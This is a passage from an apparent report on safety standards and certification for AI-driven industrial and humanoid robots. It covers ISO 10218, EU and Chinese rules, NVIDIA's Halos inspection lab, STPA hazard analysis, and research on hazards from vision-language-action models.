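The main international standard is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in February 2025 for the first time since 2011. Part 1 treats a robot on its own as "partly completed machinery" (ISO, 2025). Part 2 covers the robot application, which consists of the robot, its gripper, the objects it handles, the program for the task and any supporting equipment (ISO, 2025).

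A robot cell is an application with safeguards for people. The safeguards can be laser scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions instead of a cage (Nelson Shea, 2025, *Warning! Explicit Content*). Nelson Shea led the working group on robots that share space with people, and works for Universal Robots, which makes such robots.

ISO takes this approach because the danger depends on the job. The same arm could carry a large box of paper tissues or a small, hot metal bolt. Manufacturers had used the term "collaborative robot" for light arms with rounded edges, but such an arm is still dangerous if it is holding a knife. The new edition therefore drops the term and describes only applications as collaborative.

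Most of the rules for working near people come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification that ISO has now merged into the standard. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the ISO robotics committee, lists three such methods. A person can guide the robot by hand, or the robot can keep its distance or limit how hard it pushes.

### Keeping a distance and limiting force

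Keeping a distance is called speed and separation monitoring. Engineers calculate how close a person can come before the robot has to stop:

S = v × T + d + m

Here v is the speed at which the person approaches, T is the time the robot needs to react and stop, d is how far it moves during that time, and m is a margin for sensor errors and outstretched arms. Suppose the warehouse robot is parked at a packing table and moves its gripper towards a worker at 1 metre per second. It reacts in 0.1 seconds and takes another 0.4 to brake, so the gripper travels about 0.3 metres. The worker covers 0.8 metres in those 0.5 seconds at 1.6 metres per second, the walking speed that the standards usually assume. With a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot has to begin its stop when the worker is 1.3 metres away.

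Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it harmless. The limits depend on whether the robot clamps a part of the body or only knocks it aside. Force and pressure have separate limits because a sharp edge can cut with a force that would be harmless from a padded arm. In the 2016 specification, the force limit for the chest was 140 newtons for clamping and 280 newtons for a brief knock.

Engineers can convert the limit for a knock into a speed by treating the chest as a spring:

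v = F / √(k × μ), where 1/μ = 1/m₁ + 1/m₂

F is the force limit and k is the stiffness of the chest, which the specification gives as 25,000 newtons per metre. The mass of the body behind the chest, m₁, is 40 kilograms. The robot's effective mass, m₂, is half the mass of its moving parts plus the whole load. If the warehouse robot's arm has 20 kilograms of moving parts, the speed limit is 0.63 metres per second with an empty gripper and 0.47 with a 12-kilogram tote. A corner of the tote could exceed the pressure limit at an even lower speed. The safe speed depends on the job, which is why ISO assesses the application.

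The method also limits the work a robot can do. Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, told reporters that a robot too weak to do more than nudge people is also too weak for useful work (杨, *英伟达发布Halos软件，加速人形机器人商业化安全认证*, Wallstreetcn). In the warehouse, just holding up a 12-kilogram tote takes about 118 newtons, close to the force limit for a clamped chest. Heavier jobs have to rely on distance instead, with the robot slowing down or stopping whenever someone comes near.

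### How reliable the stop has to be

Both methods need equipment that works when a person is in danger. ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related controls, grades this equipment by its rate of dangerous failures, which are failures that would leave a person unprotected. The last column applies these rates to the warehouse fleet's 2 million robot-hours a year.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Dangerous failures per year in the fleet |
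|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 20 to 200 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 6 to 20 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 to 6 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 to 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 to 0.2 |

Under the 2011 edition, safety functions generally had to reach level d and keep working after any single fault. The new edition sets a separate default for each function. According to IBF Solutions, the default is level d for the protective stop, which sensors trigger when someone comes too close, and for the function that limits the robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres per second. The emergency stop button needs only level c, presumably because people press it after other protection has failed. Engineers can choose a different level if they justify it with a more thorough risk assessment.

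Part 1 also has a new Class I for robots so weak that they pose no significant hazard. Their controls usually need only level b. All other robots, including the one in the warehouse, belong to Class II.

Level d allows a failure rate 100 to 1,000 times as high as aviation's 10⁻⁹ per hour. The comparison is a little unfair, because aviation's figure is for a catastrophe and level d's is for the loss of one protection. Suppose the protective stop fails dangerously at 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once a year in the fleet. If one failure in 50 leads to an injury before someone notices the fault, the fleet has one injury in 50 years, or 10⁻⁸ per robot-hour. Aviation would class a crushed worker as a hazardous failure, and this rate is a tenth of the aeroplane limit for that class.

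But the one-in-50 figure depends on how often the robot needs its protective stop. A conventional robot repeats a fixed path, so it usually needs the stop only when someone walks into that path. A VLA can also move the robot towards a person by mistake. If it did so every hour, almost every failure of the stop would soon injure someone, and the fleet would have about one injury a year. So the company has to know how often the VLA makes this mistake, even if the stop is supposed to make the model irrelevant.

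Performance levels also don't count errors of perception. Engineers can estimate how often a relay will stick, which is a dangerous failure, but a neural network can fail to detect a crouching worker while all the hardware works as designed. The performance level is a good measure for a laser scanner that cuts the power when something enters its field, but it leaves out the main weakness of a learned person detector.

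### Driving, balancing and learning

ISO counts a warehouse as an industrial environment, so Part 2 applies to the robots' arms. Part 2 does not cover hazards from the movement of a mobile platform that carries an arm, so the company needs another standard for those. ISO is writing one for industrial mobile robots, ISO 26058-1, which it lists as a working draft. The United States already has a series for mobile robots, R15.08.

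Robots that balance on legs, and therefore fall when the power goes off, are further from having a standard. The proposal for ISO 25785-1, published by BSI, the British standards body, noted that no existing standard covered such robots in workplaces, although some sites were already using them. ISO now lists the standard as a committee draft, so committee members are still commenting on it. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a robotics supplier that takes part in the work, says that development began in July 2025 and should take three years, which would put publication in mid-2028.

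Even then, ISO 25785-1 will cover only the robot. ISO plans a Part 2 for applications but has not yet developed it. That is awkward for supporters of this view, who want approval to be based on the application. Both parts are also limited to workplaces that the public cannot enter.

The other missing standard concerns AI in safety functions. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in 2024. It distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that works alongside one, so the warehouse VLA would be in a different group from a network that decides when to stop for people. The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for the simplest class. For the second, engineers can identify extra properties and methods that would make up for what the standards lack. For the third,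 nobody yet knows how to identify such properties and methods.

A technical report has no requirements, so a company cannot strictly comply with it. A group led by NVIDIA is writing a successor with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which NVIDIA called "upcoming" when it launched a robot safety system in June 2026. Until the successor is published, a company that wants a neural network to trigger the protective stop has to agree with its assessor on what evidence is enough, much as Collins Aerospace had to with the FAA.

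### When a company can sign for itself

In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. For most machines, including ordinary industrial robots, both laws let the manufacturer assess the machine, keep the technical records and sign a declaration that it meets the safety requirements. No authority has to approve the machine first, which is probably the largest difference from aviation.

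The declaration is easier to defend if the manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, one that the European Commission has listed for the purpose, because the law then presumes that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission listed the new ISO 10218 on 7 September 2026, but under the old directive. It will probably have to list the standard again under the regulation before manufacturers get the same benefit there.

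The company that combines the robot, the gripper and the task into a working application is responsible for the assessment. This is often a specialist integrator, but Nelson Shea warns that many companies buy and install the equipment themselves without realising that Part 2 then applies to them. The warehouse company could easily be one of them.

For some learned systems, the regulation requires more than the manufacturer's signature. Annex I lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. The manufacturer of either must involve a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess compliance. The body can examine a sample of the design, check an individual machine, or approve and supervise the manufacturer's quality system.

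The exception covers only systems that perform a safety function. If the warehouse robots stop because a laser scanner cuts the power, the company can certify them itself, however large the VLA is. If the VLA or another neural network decides when to stop for a person, the exception may apply. It is unclear whether a network "evolves" if its developers freeze it after training. On a narrow reading, the company could avoid the notified body by freezing the network. A broad reading would fit the rule's purpose better, because a frozen network can overlook a crouching worker just as easily as one that keeps learning.

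An amendment has postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026). Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) notes that the amendment did not change the machinery deadline. Robot makers will therefore have to follow the new machinery rules for most of 2027 before the AI Act's high-risk duties apply.

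They will also have to do so without finished standards for humanoids. Le Fil Robotique describes a guide to five ISO documents on humanoid and legged robots, none of which ISO had published when the guide was written in 2026. A company can still sell a humanoid, but must show directly that the robot meets the law's general safety requirements. That leaves more to the judgement of the company, which may be assessing its own product.

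### China and the United States

China is writing standards for humanoids as a separate kind of product. A draft plan from its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). They would include methods for grading what a robot can do and a unique identifier for each robot.

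On 2 December 2026, MIIT proposed nine mandatory national standards, including one on the electrical safety of humanoids (*关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示*, 2026). Comments close on 9 December. These are proposals to start writing the standards, so the requirements may change a good deal.

Another of the nine standards would cover mechanical safety, and another ethics. Under the ethics standard, a humanoid would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot and ask before intimate physical contact, according to 周 and 张 (2026) in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. It would not be allowed to encourage emotional dependence, and users would have to be able to turn off its emotional mode with one button. ISO 10218 has no counterpart to any of these requirements because it assumes that everyone near the robot is a working adult.

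China is also planning standards for particular workplaces. 周 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准推动人形机器人走进更多场景*, describes proposed standards for humanoids in electrical substations and appliance factories. Substations need legged robots because wheeled ones cannot reach about 30% of the inspection points. The substation standard would set technical requirements for the robot and cover how it is managed throughout its use there. If the ministry completes all these projects, China will have mandatory rules for the robots themselves and rules for the work they do.

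The United States has no approval process for workplace robots, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) does not inspect them before they start work. The *Introduction to Robot Safety Standards* from aiplusinfo explains that OSHA relies on a general rule about guarding machines and on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of serious hazards. OSHA treats ISO 10218 and its American version, R15.06, as the industry's agreed standards, and an employer who ignores them will have trouble after an accident.

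Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, wants American policy to keep relying on voluntary, industry-led standards. Le Fil Robotique notes that Agility has a commercial interest in this. The company also has an interest in standards that customers trust, since it sells humanoids to warehouses and factories and cannot yet point to a finished standard.

### NVIDIA's safety system and its lab

While the standards are unfinished, suppliers have begun to offer their own route to certification. In June 2026 the chip company NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, which combines a computer, an operating system and safety software. Controls Drives Automation's *Full-stack safety system for physical AI* (2026) names Agility as the first user. Agility is building Halos into the part of Digit that detects people.

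The computer has a "safety island", a processor that is physically separate from the chips that run the AI and has its own power supply and clock. One configuration also divides the main software, with AI in one part and safety-critical functions in another. This resembles the divided computer that Nesti and colleagues tried on a rover.

One example application goes far beyond simple rated hardware. Driverless forklifts often crawl or stop inside a truck trailer because their sensors mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles. In NVIDIA's design, cameras around the loading area feed a neural network that detects people. When it detects nobody and the forklift is inside the trailer, the system turns off the forklift's own safety sensors so it can work at full speed. The system turns the sensors back on as soon as someone enters the area. Another program checks for blocked cameras, failed lights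 and unfamiliar images, and also turns the sensors back on if it finds any.

The design probably makes loading much faster, and TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, has inspected the safety concept. But if the neural network fails to detect a worker in a clear, well-lit image, the forklift keeps moving with its own protection off. Because the network's output determines when the safety-rated hardware is active, engineers still have to certify the network.

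NVIDIA also runs an inspection lab, which Agility has joined. The lab checks whether a robot maker has integrated Halos correctly and met the requirements for AI safety and cybersecurity. NVIDIA's experts compare the product with parts of Halos that they have already assessed, then issue a report and a certificate. The maker takes these to an outside certifier, such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions, for final certification. NVIDIA says this saves time because nobody has to evaluate the platform again from the beginning.

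### How independent is a supplier's lab?

The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) has accredited the lab under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. The headline of ANSI's announcement, *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026), includes the phrase "independent assurance". ANSI's president, Laurie Locascio, said the accreditation confirms the lab's competence and impartiality.

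ANAB's *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17020:2012* (2025) lists NVIDIA as a "Type C (second party) body". Under ISO/IEC 17020, a Type A body must be independent of the companies that design, make, sell or use what it inspects. A Type C body can belong to such a company if it keeps inspection sufficiently separate from the company's other work. All types must inspect impartially, but only Type A bodies are independent in the ordinary sense.

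NVIDIA has several interests in the result. It sells the computer and the software, and it earns more if the robots that use them reach the market quickly. 杨 reports that its engineers will also help customers adjust their products when the early checks find a problem, so the company may inspect its own advice. NVIDIA also leads the work on IEC 61508, a basic standard for electronic safety systems, and on the coming standard for AI in safety functions. According to NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI*, the certificate for component suppliers confirms that their parts are safe to use with NVIDIA's platform. A robot maker that switched to another chip would presumably lose much of the benefit. Liang (2026), in *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway*, sees the system as an attempt to control access to the robot market.

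Aviation's designated engineers also work for the companies they check. Like them, NVIDIA's engineers know the product better than an outsider would, and can find mistakes in how a customer has used it. But the FAA appoints the designated engineers, can withdraw their authority, and issues the certificate itself. In the Halos process, the robot maker chooses and pays a private certifier, which makes the final decision.

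How much the lab's interests matter therefore depends on what the certifier does with the lab's report. If the certifier repeats some of the tests, sees the failed ones and chooses new situations for Digit to handle, the lab's work is useful preparation. If the certifier accepts the report to save time, nobody independent has checked how the robot maker combined its own software with NVIDIA's. TÜV Rheinland is inspecting the platform separately, but that does not show that a particular robot uses it correctly. NVIDIA could remove much of the doubt by publishing how often its lab refuses a certificate and by not letting engineers inspect products they advised on.

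### One robot, any task, any room

People who prefer aviation's approach can accept nearly all of this for a robot in a fixed cell, where the arm has one task, the integrator knows every object it will lift, and the assessment takes days or weeks. But they object that a company buys a VLA so that it can give the robot new tasks without an integrator.

ISO's definition of an application includes the task program, but the warehouse robot is given a worker's sentence instead of a separate program for each task. At one hour per command, an engineer working 2,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years to assess the 2 million commands counted earlier.

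Aircraft avoid this problem because an airline can fly a new route without recertifying the aeroplane, as long as the runway, weather and load are within the limits on its type certificate. Doing the same for robots would mean approving the design, including how it behaves across many tasks, and then letting customers choose the tasks. A report on humanoids by the engineering organisation IEEE (2025) supports part of this argument. It finds that current standards are not designed for a single robot that could adapt to almost any setting.

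An integrator would answer that it is enough to assess the worst of the 2 million commands: the heaviest tote, the sharpest object, the highest speed and the narrowest aisle, because a robot that is safe in those conditions is also safe in milder ones. This is sensible for the warehouse, where the company controls what enters and can ban anything heavier than 12 kilograms. It also closely resembles an aircraft's operating limits, so the two sides are fairly close on this point.

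The worst case is much harder to find in a home. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of iMerit, which supplies AI training data, warns about homes with children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects. Part 2 of ISO 10218 excludes household use for similar reasons. Le Fil Robotique adds that the same humanoid can fall under different standards on a production line and as a service robot, so a company that moves one from the factory to a reception desk may have to restart its assessment.

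The integrator's method also assumes that danger increases steadily with weight, speed or sharpness. That is mostly true in the warehouse, but a light tote on the edge of a high shelf can be more dangerous than a heavy one on the floor. Similarly, the danger from a bottle of cleaning fluid depends on whether a child can reach the cupboard it is in. The integrator therefore has to know which combinations of object, place and person are dangerous before choosing the worst cases.

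## Can the hazards of an open-ended robot be listed in advance?

Integrators need a list of hazards to choose worst cases, and engineers need one to write requirements for a model, set the limits of a safety gate or argue a safety case. If a hazard is missing from the list, nobody writes a requirement or a test for it, and only luck or a guard meant for something else can prevent an accident.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly certain that a list includes every significant risk. Aviation has such a method, but it is much easier to apply to an aeroplane than to a robot that accepts any sentence as an instruction.

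### Fixed functions and trained crews

A functional hazard assessment starts from what the system is for. *Functional Hazard Assessment* (2015), guidance for air navigation systems, calls a description of the system's main functions the "essential pre-requisite". For an aeroplane this description is long, covering functions such as climbing, turning, slowing down on the runway and keeping the cabin under pressure, but it stays the same from the first flight to the last. The FAA has engineers look for failures of the whole aeroplane, of each system and of each piece of equipment, so they have several chances to notice a failure condition.

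Aircraft engineers also know that trained pilots will be in the cockpit. Under the FAA's *AC 25 1309 1A*, an older version of the guidance, a single failure should not significantly reduce "the ability of the crew to cope" with the result. Pilots have licences, checklists and simulator training, so engineers can predict roughly what they will do. Those predictions can still be wrong, and *Human Factors Consideration in Aircraft and System Functional Hazard Assessments* summarises a memorandum that gives manufacturers a structured way to validate them.

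A company might buy a warehouse robot to move totes, but a worker could ask it to "hold this ladder for a moment". If the VLA can work out how to grip a ladder, the robot now has a function that no engineer assessed. If the robot lets go, someone could fall 3 metres, and the worker has no checklist for that failure.

The revised robot standard leaves the assessor more to work out than the old one did. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) compares the two editions of ISO 10218-1. The 2011 edition listed six areas that every assessment had to consider, including maintenance and unexpected start-up. The 2025 edition only requires a risk assessment under ISO 12100, a general standard that has to fit every kind of machine.

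### One command, two methods

Suppose Ana tells the robot to put a tote on her packing table. In a functional hazard assessment, engineers would name a function, such as holding the tote until it is on the table, and ask how that function could fail.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) instead examines how a system is controlled. Leveson, the critic of safety cases, developed it, and *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it on real projects. Engineers first name the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury, and the hazards that could lead to them. Then they diagram who or what controls what. Here, Ana instructs the VLA, the VLA commands the grippers, and sensors report back. For each command, the engineers ask whether it could be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Finally, they look for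 what could cause each unsafe case and write constraints to prevent it.

| Method | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Functional hazard assessment of "hold the tote until it is on the table" | What if the function is lost? | The grippers go slack and the tote falls on Ana's foot |
| | What if it works incorrectly? | One gripper slips and the contents slide out onto Ana |
| | What if it is active when it should not be? | The grippers stay closed and the robot drags the tote off the table as it leaves |
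| STPA of the command "open the grippers" | What if the robot gives it? | Half the tote is over the edge of the table, so it tips off |
| | What if the robot withholds it? | Ana is already pulling the tote towards her, and the robot pulls back |
| | What if the robot mistimes it? | The grippers open before the table carries the weight |
| | What if the robot holds it too long? | The grippers keep spreading and pinch Ana's hand against the next tote |

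The hazard lists from a functional hazard assessment and STPA overlap a good deal. The methods differ in how engineers investigate why the grippers might open too early. After a functional hazard assessment, they would usually draw a fault tree and look for a bad sensor or a faulty motor. In STPA, they also ask how the command could be wrong when every part is working.

For example, in the demonstrations, the operators opened the grippers as soon as the force sensors in the robot's wrists showed that the weight had come off the arms. The VLA learned to do the same. One day the robot stops slightly short of the table, and Ana puts her hands under the tote to help. This takes the weight off the arms, so the grippers open and leave Ana holding 12 kilograms at arm's length. She drops the tote on her foot. The sensors gave correct readings, the grippers opened on command, the VLA copied the operators,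 and Ana acted sensibly.

The company could prevent this by building a scale into the table and keeping the grippers closed until the scale registers the tote. A good engineer might find the problem with either method, since the FAA counts mistakes in requirements among the causes of failure conditions. STPA makes the problem harder to overlook because the engineer has to answer a question about it.

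*A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* applies STPA to the wheel brake example in ARP 4761, the aviation guideline. Its conclusion, as quoted in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (Ladkin, 2014), was that STPA identified hazards the guideline's process had omitted, especially in software, human factors and operations. Ladkin agreed that engineers need better methods but was wary of generalising from one example. Specialists from the FAA, EASA, Brazil's ANAC, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA have studied whether STPA could be used in certification.

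### STPA in a warehouse and a clinic

Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, applied STPA to warehouse robots that carry shelves and goods at up to 2 metres per second. Negri heads robotics safety at Amazon Robotics. A neural network combines data from the robot's laser scanner and camera to detect people and obstacles. Negri listed three losses, three hazards, nine unsafe control actions and nine scenarios that could cause them. In several scenarios, nothing is broken:

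- Workers wear yellow vests, which do not match the network's training data, and the robot does not stop for them.
- The colour of the warehouse lighting shifts, and over three months the network's accuracy drops from 98.2% to 91.7% without setting off an alarm.
- The company runs 50 robots in a system designed for 20. The processing delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds, so a robot at full speed travels 36 centimetres before it reacts, instead of about 4.

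Negri turned the analysis into eight safety requirements and a supervisor that slows or stops the robot when the network's input looks unfamiliar or the network performs worse. One requirement is to detect at least 98% of hazards across 50,000 test scenarios. That allows up to 1,000 misses, and the percentage counts only hazards that someone put into the scenarios. The supervisor is still a proposal, and as of March 2026 Amazon had not scheduled either a 30-day trial with 10 robots or a six-month trial with 120.

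Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, analysed MammoBot, a University of York prototype whose two arms hold patients with little upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. Staff cannot hold them because of the radiation. With help from radiographers, robot engineers and a charity for people with spinal injuries, the team mapped the procedure as eight steps with decision points between them. They used a method called SHARD to ask what would happen at each step if an action were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. They then used STPA to look for unsafe actions by the radiographer and the patient.

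Many of the hazards that Stefanakos and colleagues found came from bad timing or a misunderstanding about what the robot was doing, not from a faulty part. A radiographer might accept the patient's posture before it is stable, or the patient might move away before the robot's arms are back in a safe position. The team tightened all 19 original requirements and added eight. One new requirement is that the X-ray stays locked until the patient is steady, the robot's arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms. The team relied on a diagram and expert opinion, not observations in a clinic, so they do not treat the results as proof of safety.

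In both studies, engineers could diagram the whole system. Negri's nine unsafe actions involve only five kinds of command or update, and MammoBot performs one task. A diagram of the warehouse robot could include "open the grippers", but nobody would think to include the ladder.

### When the movement is right and the situation is wrong

Robots that follow open-ended instructions also pose semantic hazards, in which the robot does exactly what it was told but the meaning of the situation makes the action dangerous. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of leaving a blanket on a heater and handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. Physical safety can be defined mathematically as avoiding a set of dangerous states, such as those in which the arm hits someone. The blueberry hazard has no such definition. To recognize it, the robot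 would need information about what a blueberry is, who is likely to eat it and how small children choke. The harm also tends to come later, when the robot may have left the room.

Sinha and colleagues see physical and semantic safety as ends of a spectrum. In the warehouse, a worker might ask the robot to stack a tote of bleach on a tote of ammonia cleaner. Each tote is safe to lift and the stack is stable, but if both leak, the mixture gives off toxic gas. The danger depends on the situation as well as the instruction, as in Yu and colleagues' hazard analysis for driving. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that crushing a cup, reaching for an object that has moved and mixing cleaning agents have different causes and need different safeguards. A company therefore can't rely on one sensor or rule to cover them all.

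*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether VLAs avoid such hazards. A clumsy robot can look safe because it fails at everything, so the test uses pairs of scenes that need the same movement but differ in meaning. In one pair, the task is to put a power bank on a tray in one scene and on a cooktop in the other. If the robot can do the first task but doesn't do the second, lack of skill probably isn't the reason.

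HazardArena has 51 risky tasks in seven categories: food, property, chemicals, privacy, fire, personal injury and electricity. For its main experiment, HazardArena trained four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of safe tasks and tested them on ten pairs of safe and dangerous tasks. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the dangerous ones, which were not in the demonstrations. In simulation, π0, the best of the four, completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones. The 33% understates the danger because it excludes runs in which the robot fumbled at the last moment. In 61% of the dangerous runs, π0 got far enough for harm to be imminent.

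They then repeated the test on a real arm, running each instruction 100 times and using a soft mannequin as the baby and harmless stand-ins for the other dangers. They also tried refusal training, which adds examples of the robot starting a dangerous task and then returning to its rest position. The table shows the percentage of trials in which π0 completed the task.

| Task | Dangerous version | Dangerous version after refusal training | Safe version | Safe version after refusal training |
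|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand something to a baby | 82 | 0 | 89 | 83 |
| Insert something into an outlet | 25 | 1 | 33 | 33 |
| Throw away a cigarette | 33 | 0 | 37 | 55 |
| Mix cleaning agents | 17 | 1 | 29 | 31 |
| Throw away valuables | 41 | 0 | 42 | 35 |
| Average | 39.6 | 0.4 | 46.0 | 47.4 |

Refusal training worked very well for hazards that were already on the list. But the team generated the training refusals from the same kinds of scenes it used in the tests, so the result does not show how the robot would handle a danger outside that list. In simulation, most of the remaining failures were in pairs whose safe and dangerous versions look alike. The models may have learned to refuse certain words and objects rather than to recognise danger.

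Chen and colleagues also used a separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, to detect dangerous tasks and stop the VLA. It detected every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but no property hazards, and it wrongly stopped a third of the safe tasks in the fire category.

### Predicting danger from the robot's camera

If engineers can't list every dangerous situation, perhaps a model could recognise one as it develops. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, tested three vision-language models on recordings from three case studies: a robot driving indoors among people, a TIAGo robot avoiding obstacles indoors, and a robot moving through outdoor crowds. The models had to label 34,912 moments as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, using the latest 2 to 32 camera images and, in some tests, speed and laser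 data.

The highest accuracy was 73.4%, but 71.6% of the moments were safe, so a program that always answered "safe" would have done almost as well. No combination of model and settings recognised more than about 15 of the 1,419 unsafe moments (1.06%).

The models did better at warning in advance. The recordings contain 86 unsafe events, and the best configurations gave some warning before 84 of them. A model that warned constantly would have warned before all 86, so Farooq and colleagues also counted usable warnings, which left the robot enough time to stop but came no more than five seconds earlier than necessary. The best configuration gave usable warnings for 19 events, or 22%. It warned too early for 49, too late for 11 and not at all for 7.

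They conclude that general-purpose models can support early safety monitoring. That seems generous for these three, although they have only 7 to 8 billion parameters and had no training for the task. Larger models may do much better. The labels cover only distance and contact, which a laser scanner can measure directly. Nobody tested the three models on semantic hazards, where their general knowledge would be most useful.

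### The argument that no list can be complete

Sceptics can combine these findings into an argument against certifying an open-ended robot at all:

1. Engineers can protect people only from hazards they have identified.
2. Whether a movement is hazardous depends on the instruction, the objects, the place and the people nearby.
3. A robot that accepts any sentence will meet combinations of these that nobody has examined.
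4. No known rule picks out all the dangerous combinations in advance.
5. Any list that engineers write before release will therefore leave out some hazards.
6. Nobody can therefore show before release that the robot is safe enough.

HazardArena is good evidence that danger depends on context, and Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list all the semantic constraints. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) calls risks that nobody has identified or anticipated "ontological" defeaters. Engineers cannot deliberately collect data on these risks, as they can for a known gap in their data.

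So the list will be incomplete, but the robot could still be safe enough. Aircraft hazard lists are incomplete too, and authorities approve aircraft when they have good reason to think that the missing hazards are rare. A robot maker needs a similar reason to think that the hazards missing from its own list are rare.

Engineers can also protect people from some hazards they have not identified. A limit on the arm's force protects Ana whatever made the arm touch her. An endless variety of situations can also lead to a limited variety of harms. The FAA's windshear system has only a few failure conditions because it only issues warnings. The warehouse robot also has a limited set of joint movements, but their consequences depend on what it is holding and where it puts it. It is therefore useful to ask how far a company can narrow those consequences.

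### Restrict the tasks

Suppose the company allows five commands, for sealed totes only, at 200 marked places. That leaves 1,000 combinations. At an hour each, one engineer could assess them in half a year, compared with 1,000 years for the 2 million commands counted earlier. If workers choose commands from a screen, they cannot send the VLA a request such as "hold this ladder".

The restriction has to cover objects and places as well as actions, because the dangerous tasks in HazardArena use the same skills as the safe ones. Approving every use of "pick up and place" would include putting the power bank on the cooktop. The restriction also does not remove hazards like the one at the packing table, since Ana's hands were not part of any command. But with so few tasks, engineers have time to analyse each one as carefully as the York team analysed MammoBot. This approach suits a warehouse,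 but a household robot with only five commands would be hard to sell.

### Classify by energy and contact

There are far fewer ways to injure a person than to phrase a request, so engineers could list harmful contacts and releases of energy, such as crushing, cutting, burning and falling loads, and limit each one whatever the task. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (2025) similarly describes a scenario by measurable quantities such as speed and distance, and calculates a continuous danger score from them instead of estimating how likely the scenario is.

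Defining hazards by energy works well for unexpected instructions. A 12-kilogram tote on a shelf 2 metres up can release about 235 joules if it falls, whether it contains books or bottles and whatever the worker told the robot to do. A rule against leaving an object with that much potential energy on an unguarded edge covers cases that nobody listed.

This approach works only when the robot can measure the source of the danger. The blueberry carries almost no energy, and the robot can place the blanket on the heater very gently. Most of HazardArena's categories have the same problem, because the harm comes from a chemical, a flame, an electrical outlet or the loss of something valuable. The tags on the totes could help with some of these, for instance by keeping bleach and ammonia in separate aisles, but only if someone has already thought of the combination. The company therefore still needs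 a list of semantic hazards.

### Let a model propose hazards for people to check

A language model's training text describes far more accidents than any warehouse engineer has read about. Given the instruction "hold this ladder", the model would very likely list the risk that someone could fall. *ARGOS* (2026) uses a language model to list a scenario's obvious risks, such as a collision, secondary risks, such as a load falling after an emergency stop, and rare risks, such as sunlight blinding a sensor.

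*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that drafts a complete STPA. For every control action, the program creates four entries, one for each way the action could be unsafe. The language model must fill each entry or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot skip any. But the model also drafts the list of controllers and their actions, and if it leaves out an action, the program creates no entries for that action.

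With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Some of that spread may come from differences between the systems, but a reader of 45 sensible entries can't easily tell whether another model would have found more. More capable models seem to miss less. When Tetteh and colleagues had the tool analyse itself, a strong pair of models recovered all eight of their rules for running such a tool safely, and a weaker pair recovered three.

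This kind of help is useful during design, as long as the engineers keep looking for hazards themselves, but it is harder to rely on while the robot is working. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) has a language model analyse each command before the robot acts. The model checks the task, the surroundings and the user for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards, which makes 12 cells per command. Two million commands would produce 24 million cells, far too many for people to check. In practice the robot would act on an unchecked list, and a blind spot like the one for property hazards in HazardArena would reach the warehouse floor uncorrected.

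### Keep the list open after release

Safety engineers rarely treat a hazard list as finished. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes hazard identification as work repeated throughout a system's life. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), a paper on automated driving, argues that developers can reduce but never eliminate their uncertainty about an open world, so they have to monitor vehicles in use.

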